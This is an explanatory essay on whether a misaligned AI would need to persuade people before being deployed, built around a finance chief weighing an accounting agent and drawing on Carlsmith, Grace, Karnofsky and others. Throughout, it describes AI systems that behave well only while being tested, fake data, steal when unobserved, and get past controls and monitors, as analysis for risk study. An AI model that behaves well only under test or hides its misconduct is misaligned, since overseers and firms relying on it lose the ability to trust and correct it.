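# Would a misaligned AI need to persuade people before being deployed and trusted?

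## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Much of the concern about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) centres on misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, in ways they would object to. Some people doubt this concern because they think a program on a server can do little until people connect it to money, machinery or other people, and that nobody will do that for a system they have no grounds to trust. On this view, the system would first have to persuade people to use it. Critics reply that companies and individuals take up new products for many reasons, and that early adopters, who use a technology before most people do and before its safety is well known, do not wait for reassurance.

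Suppose a firm's finance chief must decide whether to let a capable AI agent (a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) run the firm's accounts. The agent would match bank statements to the ledger, post entries, close the books each month and, in the fullest version of the role, pay suppliers. Suppose also that the agent is misaligned and nobody at the firm knows it. The question is whether the agent would need to persuade anyone before the firm deployed and trusted it.

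Finance chiefs already face milder versions of this choice. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Jake Shuster describes running bank reconciliations, the monthly close and the reforecast through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He works at Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees, seven of them in accounting and financial planning. According to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, the bank has worked with Anthropic's engineers on agents that account for trades and vet new clients. The bank's technology chief called the work early-stage in an interview the article relays.

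The word "capable" still overstates what AI agents can do. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. Mercor and the finance-software firm Ramp built the test, and both have a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a finance chief who rejected such an agent today could do so for the ordinary reason that it gets the books wrong. The dispute is about a later agent that does the work well enough for a finance chief to want to use it.

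### The claim in four premises

Written out as an argument, the doubt runs as follows.

1. An AI system can do large-scale harm only if it has real-world influence, meaning some control over money, machines, computer networks or people's decisions.
2. People control access to that influence.
3. People withhold access until something convinces them that the system is safe to use.
4. Convincing enough of them takes substantial persuasion by the system.

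It follows that a misaligned AI would have to succeed at substantial persuasion before it could do large-scale harm.

Some defenders of the first two premises start from what power consists of. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), observes that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, listen to them or pay them. She argues that an AI system's power would depend in the same way on what society allowed it, and that people may choose to allow it little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise treat power, the ability to modify one's environment, as what is at stake, rather than intelligence. They also give the clearest recent statement of the third premise, that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gave it consequential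 decisions. Because they ask for a record of performance rather than an argument, a reader can accept premise 3 and reject premise 4.

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or choose by communicating with them. The most useful definition of "substantial" persuasion is persuasion that gets someone to agree to something they would otherwise have refused. That may take less than the word suggests. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that a powerful AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The paper does not expect an AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and says an AI probably wouldn't need to be that persuasive to reach its goals. Getting a finance chief to drop an approval step is easier than either, but it still counts as substantial if the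 chief would otherwise have refused.

If one premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, but that would not make a catastrophe likely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) treats whether a dangerous system is released and whether humanity then fails to stop it as separate questions. He thinks people might well notice the trouble and correct it. The claim about persuasion concerns only how such a system comes to be used.

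### Who has to be convinced

Premise 4 refers to convincing "enough" people, and the claim changes considerably depending on how many that is. In the public version, most ordinary people must be convinced before a system gains much influence. In the gatekeeper version, only a few gatekeepers must be convinced, meaning people or bodies whose consent a deployment needs, such as a developer's leadership, a regulator or an employer. In the willing-actor version, only one actor must agree, and it can be anyone who has both the system and the means to use it.

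Evidence can refute the public version of the claim without refuting the gatekeeper version. If most people in a survey said they distrust AI but use it every day, that would show mass use without mass conviction. It wouldn't show whether a bank regulator or an AI company's board approves systems without being convinced. Gatekeepers often know more than ordinary users and are accountable for the result. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of Aptitude Software, told The Daily Upside that if an AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements". Evidence can also refute the gatekeeper version without refuting the public version. At a firm like Garner Health, the finance chief and perhaps the board and the auditors make the decision, and the other employees don't need to have a view on it.

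The chance of deployment also depends on whether it needs several consents or only one. Where one deployment needs several consents, any refusal stops it. If three gatekeepers each agree independently with probability 0.2, the chance that all three agree is 0.2³, or 0.008. Where many actors can each deploy a system alone, one acceptance is enough. If each of twenty firms agrees independently with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 0.64. These numbers are invented, and real decisions are not independent. Every developer faces the same difficulty in making a system safe, which Carlsmith gives as one reason outcomes might be correlated. Developers also watch each other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a laboratory that holds back a system its safety experts doubt, after which the next laboratory chooses to deploy.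 Competitive pressure, the disadvantage of holding back when rivals do not, can then lead others to deploy too.

In the willing-actor version, one actor's agreement matters for catastrophic risk only if that actor can give the system enough influence to do large-scale harm, or if the system can use what it gets to gain more. Access to one firm's ledger, for example, does not by itself give the system control over the world economy.

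### Misalignment, deployment, trust and reliance

Misalignment differs from incompetence. Carlsmith reserves the term "misaligned behavior" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, where the system acts competently towards something its designers did not want. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody involved means any harm. For example, a bookkeeping agent that misreads a contract and records the wrong expense is incompetent, while one that hides a loss because its training rewarded tidy month-ends is misaligned. The failures that Benchek and colleagues catalogued look mostly like the contract error. Among the low-scoring runs they examined from the three best models, they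 attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to faulty reasoning.

A misaligned system may behave well in every situation its testers thought of but badly in one that arises later.

Carlsmith defines deployment as moving a system out of development and testing into a position of real-world influence. This includes influence through people who follow the system's instructions, so an agent that only gives advice can still count as deployed. He treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but notes that it is often a long process in which many separate decisions each give the system somewhat more influence.

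Finance departments show how an AI can be given authority in steps. Paqvalén distinguishes between asking an AI to analyse data, to make a recommendation, to prepare a journal entry for a person to approve, and to act on its own, and he wants different controls for each. Other finance chiefs seem to draw similar lines. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reports that 52% of them would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or the timing of payments, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* advises mid-sized firms to automate reconciliation and approvals before they give agents independent authority to move money. When authority is extended this way, there may be no single decision to "deploy" the agent, only a series of smaller ones in which good work at one step becomes a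 reason for allowing the next.

Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Fewer people have to agree to it, because customers and the public have no part in the decision. Unintentional deployment happens when a system gains real-world influence without anyone deciding to release it. Carlsmith's example is a system that breaks out of its training environment.

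Trust and reliance occur separately more often than everyday speech suggests. Trust is the belief that a system will behave as wanted when nobody checks it. Reliance is acting on a system's output, or letting it act, whether or not one trusts it. Carlsmith illustrates reliance with little trust by describing a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own money and not his client's. The client pays Bob for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and counts on law and reputation for the rest. In The Daily Upside, Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain firm Metallicus, proposes the same arrangement for AI, in which permission to prepare a payment request does not give an agent authority to approve and execute it.

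People may also want a system more than they trust it. The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* reports a survey by BILL, a company that sells finance software, in which nearly 90% of US accounting firms called themselves ambitious about AI but only about half said they trusted the accuracy of its data "somewhat". BILL was launching a product to close that gap, so the figures deserve caution. Grace, arguing from the sceptical side, makes the general point that if people cannot verify a system's aims, using it carries an expected harm, which gives them reason to prefer a human or a simpler tool, but the system's advantage may be large enough that they use it anyway. Premise 3 is the claim that people do not rely on a system until they trust it.

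### Four routes into use

A system can come into use through persuasion, as when the accounting agent argues the finance chief out of an approval step she had meant to keep. It can also be adopted for its demonstrated usefulness, a record of doing tasks well, without trying to persuade anyone. For example, the agent closes twelve months of books without an error, and the chief gives it the supplier payments too. Deception means causing false beliefs, here mainly by behaving well under test and differently later. An agent comes into use this way if it keeps honest books for the trial period because it has worked out that it is on trial. Existing demand can also lead to adoption, as when the firm wants a faster monthly close and buys the agent before it has done any work.

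When a vendor's salespeople win over a customer, humans do the persuading, and a misaligned system benefits without any persuasive skill of its own. For this claim, such cases count as demand. So do the company cards that PYMNTS describes. AI agents use them to buy supplies and pay vendors within set spending limits, and did not have to ask for them.

Usefulness and deception are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the finance chief sees twelve clean closes either way. The difference lies in why the agent behaved well, and Carlsmith points out that a system that wanted to be deployed would have good reason to make itself useful first. An agent that behaves well throughout its trial without considering that it is being tested, and goes wrong only when circumstances change, has deceived nobody and was deployed because it was useful. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which surveys and classifies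 the risks described in other publications, includes both a misaligned system that keeps up an appearance of alignment until it is deployed and one that uses persuasion or manipulation to get people to hand over resources. If a clean test record is what convinces people, premise 3 can be true and premise 4 false.

### What would count as evidence

Each premise makes a difference to what one should expect to observe.

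| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large-scale harm needs real-world influence | Harm stays small wherever systems lack money, network access or an audience | A system with almost no access does serious damage |
| 2. People control access | Systems keep within the permissions people gave them, and people can take those permissions back | A system obtains accounts, machines or data that nobody gave it |
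| 3. People withhold access until convinced | People who doubt a system's safety decline to use it, and access widens only after good evidence | People hand over consequential work while doubting the system, or carry on after its faults become known |
| 4. Convincing enough of them takes substantial persuasion | Doubters hold out against good records and competitive pressure, and give way only to sustained argument from the system | Enough people agree without any argument from the system |

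Refusals are hard to interpret as evidence for premise 3. A finance chief who keeps today's agents away from the ledger may be doing so only because they make mistakes, and she might let them in once they stop. Acceptance is also hard to interpret, because someone who relies on a chatbot for a recipe risks very little and might be far stricter about payroll. The PYMNTS figures on budgets and liquidity bear on the gatekeeper version of the claim, because finance chiefs are gatekeepers. But the figures record what those chiefs would permit, which may differ from what they do permit once a competitor closes its books in a day.

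## The argument that an AI must first earn trust

There is a good case that people withhold access from an AI until something convinces them to trust it. A firm usually tries an unfamiliar tool on low-stakes work first, and gives it more access only if the trial goes well.

### Trust in stages

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a well-known thought experiment about a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the goal literally, works out that power over the world's resources would help, and ends up turning what people need for survival into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor instead consider a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it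 down and redesign it. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, and argue that a system without common sense would therefore fail long before anyone gave it decisions that matter.

The reasoning works if the defect that would make a system dangerous with great power also shows when it has very little. That seems true of an agent that reads instructions too literally. If it were told to close the books as fast as possible, it might invent a figure to clear an unmatched payment in its first month, and the finance chief would have a fair chance of catching it. A defect that shows only when the stakes are high would go undetected while the system was earning trust.

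Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from decisions about individuals. They list about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what a person will do, covering such things as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute much of the delay to safety, because testers struggle to foresee every condition a complicated model will meet. But one of their examples also counts against the argument, because a flawed tool reached hospitals after testing well, without having to persuade anyone. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors give to treat sepsis, so in testing the model used information that it would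 not have in time to be useful.

### Distrust as a cost

Grace reaches a similar conclusion in her "Trust" argument, one of the counterarguments she lists for AI Impacts. It assumes that AI systems with goals of their own turn out to be only mildly better than people working with simpler software. She thinks this is plausible because people get the new tools too. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. If the advantage is that small, doubts about the agent's goals can decide whether it gets the work, and a slightly misaligned system also does the job slightly worse. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the work to go to people and simpler systems where trustworthiness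 matters.

Grace concedes a lot by allowing that a large enough advantage may outweigh the distrust. Let A be what the agent saves the firm compared with the next best option, p the chance that it is misaligned, and L the loss if it is. A finance chief who cares only about expected cost will use the agent when A is greater than p × L. If the loss would be $10 million, she will use an agent that saves $400,000 as long as she puts the risk below 4%, and one that saves $2 million as long as she puts it below 20%. These figures are invented, and a cautious chief would demand a wider margin. But if she puts the risk at 15%, she plainly does not trust the agent, yet she will still use it to save $2 million. Grace's argument therefore supports the premise about withholding access only while the advantage stays small.

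Carlsmith applies the same idea to society as a whole. His chapter on deployment starts from the presumption that people don't use unsafe technology. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he writes, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than die in crashes all the time. Similarly, if designers could not give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, the robots would probably be impossible to sell at a profit, rather than being widely used and killing many cats. He expects caution to grow with the stakes, and notes that failures are expensive for the companies responsible, as the 737 MAX was for Boeing.

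He says we should believe this unless there is a counterargument, and then gives one. People will turn down systems that behave too badly to be useful, so the systems to worry about are those that behave well enough to be attractive. Planes are a poor guide to these systems because engineers understand the physics that keeps a plane up, whereas developers mostly learn what a large AI model will do by running it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) similarly objects to the "normal technology" view on the grounds that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Planes also don't adjust their behaviour to who is watching in order to look safer than they are, so a passenger can use ten thousand safe landings to predict the next one.

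### What a test selects for

A trial sorts systems by how they behave during it. Suppose that firms try out 1,000 systems, of which 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned. Of the misaligned systems, 50 blunder like the paperclip robot, and 50 are "test-wise", meaning that they behave well whenever someone is testing them. Aligned and test-wise systems each pass a trial with probability 0.9, since both make ordinary mistakes, and blunderers pass with probability 0.5. If firms run five independent trials and keep only the systems that pass all five, 59% (0.9⁵) of the aligned and test-wise systems remain, compared with 3% (0.5⁵) of the blunderers. That leaves about 531 aligned systems, 30 test-wise ones and 2 blunderers.

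The trials have reduced the misaligned share from 10% to about 5.5%. More trials of the same kind would barely reduce it further, and no number of them could bring it below 50 in 950, or 5.3%, because they can't distinguish test-wise systems from aligned ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is sound for the blunderers, but how reassuring it is overall depends on how many misaligned systems are test-wise, which nobody knows.

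Carlsmith gives a reason to expect misaligned systems to get better at appearing trustworthy as they become more capable. Deployment would give a system influence, which helps with most long-term objectives. A system that plans ahead and has different objectives from its developers would therefore have reason to get itself deployed. If it also understood what its testers were looking for, it would do useful work, avoid anything likely to get it corrected, and behave badly only when doing so would serve its objectives. The better it foresaw consequences, the fewer revealing mistakes it would make, though Carlsmith allows that people could also get better at detecting bad behaviour. He also expects such a system to try to persuade people that its aims match theirs, perhaps with appeals about how they ought to treat it. But it could behave well without persuading anyone, and twelve clean monthly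 closes may be enough for a finance chief to trust it.

Behaviour that defeats a test does not even require a mind. Carlsmith describes an episode in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from copying themselves too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped copying there. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform some of their tasks only part of the time, which let some of them pass the test and speed up afterwards. Nobody designed the organisms to cheat, and they had no plans. The behaviour evolved because the test deleted the organisms it caught and left the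 others to keep copying themselves.

A system can also pass its tests without deceiving anyone and still go wrong later. Carlsmith describes an AI that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to find green arrows rather than exits, and its developers will discover this only when they give it a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Neither this AI nor one that behaves well as part of a plan has to win an argument to earn a good record, so the difference between them doesn't matter for premise 4, the claim that convincing people takes substantial persuasion by the system.

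### Fixing the faults that people can see

Developers retrain a system that fails and test it again, rather than simply rejecting it, and this changes what a good record means. Holden Karnofsky illustrates this with a story in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. Early in the story, companies sell AI systems for customer service, and some of these give false information about products, insult customers or explain how to do something illegal. The companies train them against this, and the incidents become much rarer. Some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety, since a company needs a well-behaved product to sell it. Up to this point, the story supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

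Later the systems do research and manage money. Some fake data to make their results look better, and some steal from bank accounts to meet a profit target. As before, the companies penalise the behaviour, build more simulated situations that might provoke it, and train against it there too. Incidents become rare again, but in the story the training has taught the systems to avoid only theft that people would eventually discover. An executive shows a worried colleague a chart of falling incident rates and argues that a large enough model should have none at all. The colleague replies that the chart would look the same if the systems had become more patient and harder to catch.

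If retraining is followed by fewer incidents of deception, the systems may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch them. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. He thinks systems that are good at judging when they would be caught could be useful if people audited them often enough in real work. Even then, systems that behave well while people hold power over them may not do so when people no longer hold it. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to daughters who flattered him until they had it.

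Karnofsky presents the story as an illustration. It assumes that the world prepares little, and he says his case for worry is not "anywhere near watertight", because training by reward and penalty might produce systems that do what people would want. But the story shows how someone could be convinced that a misaligned system is safe without the system saying a word to them, since the executive trusts a chart that his own staff produced.

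### Whether deception is an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, noting that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, for developers to work on before and throughout deployment. Testers have advantages that an employer vetting a job applicant lacks. They can examine a model's internals, though how much that helps depends on the model's design and on how much developers invest in the research. Progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception. A system that fools its testers must still get past controls that do not depend on knowing its aims.

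At the finance chief's firm, those controls might include giving the agent access only to the accounts it needs, having a simpler program match every payment to a purchase order, and automatically stopping all payments once they exceed a set total. Even a dishonest agent that passed every test might then find little to steal. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against the most obvious safeguard, having a person approve each action. They say that in most settings the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the firm loses out to a rival with a less safe arrangement. The controls have to be cheap enough for the firm to keep using them.

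The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up very quickly, published a direct reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that controls are valuable while systems are close to human ability, but doubts that they will hold against systems far beyond it. It compares the problem to espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know who your friends are and that your enemies have limited resources. An intelligence agency can assume neither, so however good its computer security is, it still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies.

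The reply also disputes that people extend trust in stages. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a general-purpose chatbot without any of that, and the hospital may never find out. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. The criticism is strong evidence against the idea that an institution always stands between a system and its users. It is weaker evidence that people skip the stages for high-stakes decisions, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

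Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly does not address their argument. They point out that a system's availability does not show how much people use it or for what. On safety, they went further than before, writing that controlling AI without first aligning it does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves in a repeating cycle.

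Later in 2025 the two camps set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Until AI can do virtually everything that people can, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as those industries become convinced that the systems are reliable enough. Critics of the "normal technology" view therefore accept something close to premise 3. Both camps also expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They don't claim that models recognise when someone is testing them. Even so, if both expectations are right, industries will hand tasks to systems that have passed reliability checks but are misaligned in ways the checks missed.

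The authors conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This is advice, whereas premise 3 is a prediction about what people will do. The camps still differ over whether such limits can hold. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of deployment, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Neither side relies on tests to keep misaligned systems out of use, but the argument from trust in stages depends on tests doing this.

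### Whether passing a test is persuasion

A defender of the original claim could reply that twelve clean closes change the finance chief's mind, and that a system that produced them for that purpose has, in a sense, persuaded her. Con artists similarly repay a small loan promptly so that the victim will offer a large one, and most people would call the prompt repayment part of the persuasion.

There are good reasons not to define "persuasion" that broadly, although the word can be used that way. Persuasion, as defined earlier, works by communicating with people. If any conduct that leaves an observer better disposed counted as communication, a bridge that holds when engineers load it with lorries would count as persuading them. And if every kind of convincing evidence counted as persuasion, premise 4 would add almost nothing to premise 3, that something has to convince people.

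| What wins the finance chief's approval | Persuasion in the wide sense | Persuasion by communicating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent argues that her approval step is a waste of time | Yes | Yes |
| An auditor questions an entry, and the agent gives a false explanation that satisfies him | Yes | Yes |
| The agent keeps clean books because it has worked out that it is on trial | Yes | No |
| The agent keeps clean books and has no view about the trial | Yes, if any convincing record counts | No |

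The auditor's case shows that the boundary is not always clear. Testers ask systems questions, and a lie in reply is communication. The lie is substantial persuasion if the auditor would otherwise have refused, but not if he was checking a routine entry and would have passed it with any plausible answer.

The choice of meaning matters because doubt about catastrophic risk draws on the idea that wary people are hard to talk into things. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an agent is less likely to argue a finance chief out of her safeguards. But the prediction has little bearing on an agent that does a year of good work, because hiring it then looks to her like serving her own interests. She also set the test herself, so the agent did not have to win her attention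 or overcome her suspicion of its motives.

Someone who prefers the wide sense can keep premise 4, but it is no longer reassuring. It then means that a misaligned system must look safe to the people who examine it, which Carlsmith and Karnofsky agree with and which is what worries them. In the narrow sense the premise would be reassuring if it were true, but a test-wise system, or one that has merely learned to follow green arrows, could reach deployment without doing what the premise requires. The remaining disagreement is about how often the examiners would notice that something was wrong, and how much the system could do if they didn't.

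## Why people might deploy a dangerous AI without being persuaded

Someone who suspects that a system is misaligned may still deploy it. A developer also considers the potential profit, what rivals are likely to do, and how much of any damage it would bear itself. These considerations can favor deployment without any persuasion by the system, which often couldn't influence them anyway.

### What goes into the decision

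Carlsmith imagines a laboratory, company or government that has a misaligned system and must choose whether to deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. He explains a decision to deploy by what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and what they expect to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not.

Deception by an AI system is one of several influences on what decision-makers believe about its safety. Their beliefs also depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, what they have learned from earlier failures, and how well they reason in general. Their reasons to deploy the system include profit, power, cures for diseases, prestige, the thrill of discovery, and the chance to keep up with a competitor or get in first. Their reasons not to deploy it include the risk of a product that doesn't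 sell, lawsuits, regulation, harm to themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else.

Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and gives no numbers, but one can write it as a rule. Let q be the probability that the decision-makers assign to misalignment, A the net gain they expect if the system is aligned, M the net gain if it is misaligned, and H the value of holding back. They deploy when

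(1 − q) × A + q × M > H.

A system that persuaded people to deploy it would do so mainly by lowering q. But a large A can outweigh a high q, as it did for the finance chief who still used an agent at a 15% risk of misalignment. A high q can also be outweighed if M is not very negative, and Carlsmith gives reasons why M might look tolerable. A system that will seek power later can still earn money or solve problems in the meantime, and its owners may expect to contain any trouble or think it will arise only in rare circumstances. If M is greater than H, they will deploy the system even when they are certain it is misaligned.

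M can also look tolerable because most of the loss falls on other people. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters don't bear most of the harm they cause. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) bases its argument on the same point and gives two examples of people who know about the danger and contribute to it anyway.

Suppose someone needs a lawyer and can hire a human for $10,000 or an AI for $100. They believe that the AI has bad motives of its own and that giving work to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity. They care about this, but a single case adds very little to the problem, and they won't spend another $9,900 to avoid that small contribution.

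Grace's other example is someone who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They believe that models will threaten humanity's existence at some size, but they don't know which size, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model is large enough. Calling the project off would badly damage their career. If they valued humanity's future at ten times their career, a 1% chance of losing that future would matter as much to them as a tenth of their career. Grace supposes that they value humanity's future less than that, so they deploy the model.

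One objection to the comparison with climate change is that human extinction would kill the person making the choice, which carbon emissions usually don't. Carlsmith accepts that this difference is important, but answers that any single deployment may add little to the risk, and that plenty of people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a discovery. Grace adds that the catastrophe might come decades after the decisions that led to it, so the person enjoys the benefits first. Her argument is weaker for a danger that people expect within months. It also works better for the client than for the developer, since the risk added by one more legal case is negligible and the risk added by the largest model in the world may not be.

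### How a rival changes the calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of a laboratory expects a private gain of B = 1 if she deploys a system and it is aligned, a private loss of L = 50 if she deploys it and it is misaligned, and nothing if she holds back. Let q be the probability she assigns to the system being misaligned. Deploying has a positive expected value for her when (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L, which means when q is below B/(B + L) = 1/51, or about 2%. If she puts q at 5%, deploying has an expected value of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, so she holds back.

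Now suppose she thinks that if the system is misaligned and she holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will cause the same loss anyway. Holding back then prevents an expected loss of only 10 instead of 50, so the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At q = 5%, deploying is now better than holding back by 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so she deploys, even though she thinks the system is just as likely to be misaligned as she did before.

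This calculation assumes that she counts only her own gains and losses and cares only about their expected value. It also assumes that two deployments do no more damage than one, and that the rival's presence doesn't reduce her gain. She gets the gain only if the system is aligned, but this matters little, since the thresholds would be 2% and 10% if she got it either way. The most important assumption is that the rival's system has the same fault as hers. If each system had an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, her restraint would prevent nearly all of the loss that her system might cause, and her threshold would stay close to 2%. A rival therefore has the most effect when all developers use similar methods and are likely to make similar mistakes.

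With these numbers, she deploys if she thinks the rival is more than 62% likely to cause the loss, and holds back otherwise. If the rival runs the same calculation about her, each laboratory does what it expects the other to do, so both holding back and both deploying are stable outcomes. Evidence about the rival can convince her to deploy without convincing her that the system is safe. Premise 3, the claim that people withhold access until convinced, requires her to be convinced of the system's safety.

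The threshold that is right for her is far too high for everyone else. If the rest of the world would lose another 4,950 in a failure and gain nothing from a success, deployment would be worth the risk to society only if q were below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

### When any one of many can deploy

The earlier calculation for twenty firms applies to developers too. If n developers each independently deploy a dangerous AI with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, that chance is 65% with ten developers and over 99% with fifty.

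The chance that at least one of them deploys is much lower if their decisions are linked. If all ten read the same safety evaluation and always follow it, they all deploy or all refuse, and the chance of any deployment is 10%. If they are equally likely to act as one or decide separately, it is about 38%. Carlsmith expects beliefs, values and incentives to vary more as more actors become able to build advanced systems. Some will be overconfident about their own system, some will care more about profit, and some will work in countries where no regulator or court would hold them to account. He also expects those who spend less on safety to scale up their systems faster, which could put the most powerful ones in the hands of the least careful developers, though he notes that careful developers may have better access to money and talent.

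None of these actors needs to be selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want only what is good for everyone. Each member can take some step alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. Suppose each estimate equals the true value V plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution F. A harmful step then looks beneficial to any given member with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N members makes the mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

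If errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful step has V = −1, a single member wrongly takes it about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one does is about one half, and with five it is 58%. The average of their estimates may be quite accurate, but the group acts on the highest one. For the same reason, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, where many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. He reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm".

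The curse and Grace's argument undermine different premises of the original claim. The client who hires the AI lawyer distrusts it but uses it anyway, which contradicts premise 3. A developer affected by the curse sincerely believes that the system is safe, so premise 3 holds. Premise 4 fails instead, because the developer's belief comes from an ordinary error of judgment that the system did nothing to cause.

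Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies that don't need a regulator. People in this position can share their evidence, or ask what it would mean if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group. In a version of the model where members know how large the errors tend to be, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. A developer who noticed that several well-informed competitors had declined to release a similar system could reason this way and hold back. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a general principle against acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that they themselves concede the historical record does not support it. That is a good objection to discouraging lone action in general, because many useful steps also began with one person whom others thought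 wrong. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, which concerns how often somebody acts on a harmful option, not how many options are harmful.

When several parties must consent to a deployment, the bias is instead against deployment, because one overly pessimistic gatekeeper can stop a good system. This makes the gatekeeper version of the claim more plausible than the willing-actor version.

### Racing with the risk in view

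The laboratory head in the earlier example took her system's safety as given. Developers can also choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

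A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It also falls with a smaller µ, because skill then matters less and corner-cutting matters more.

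Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

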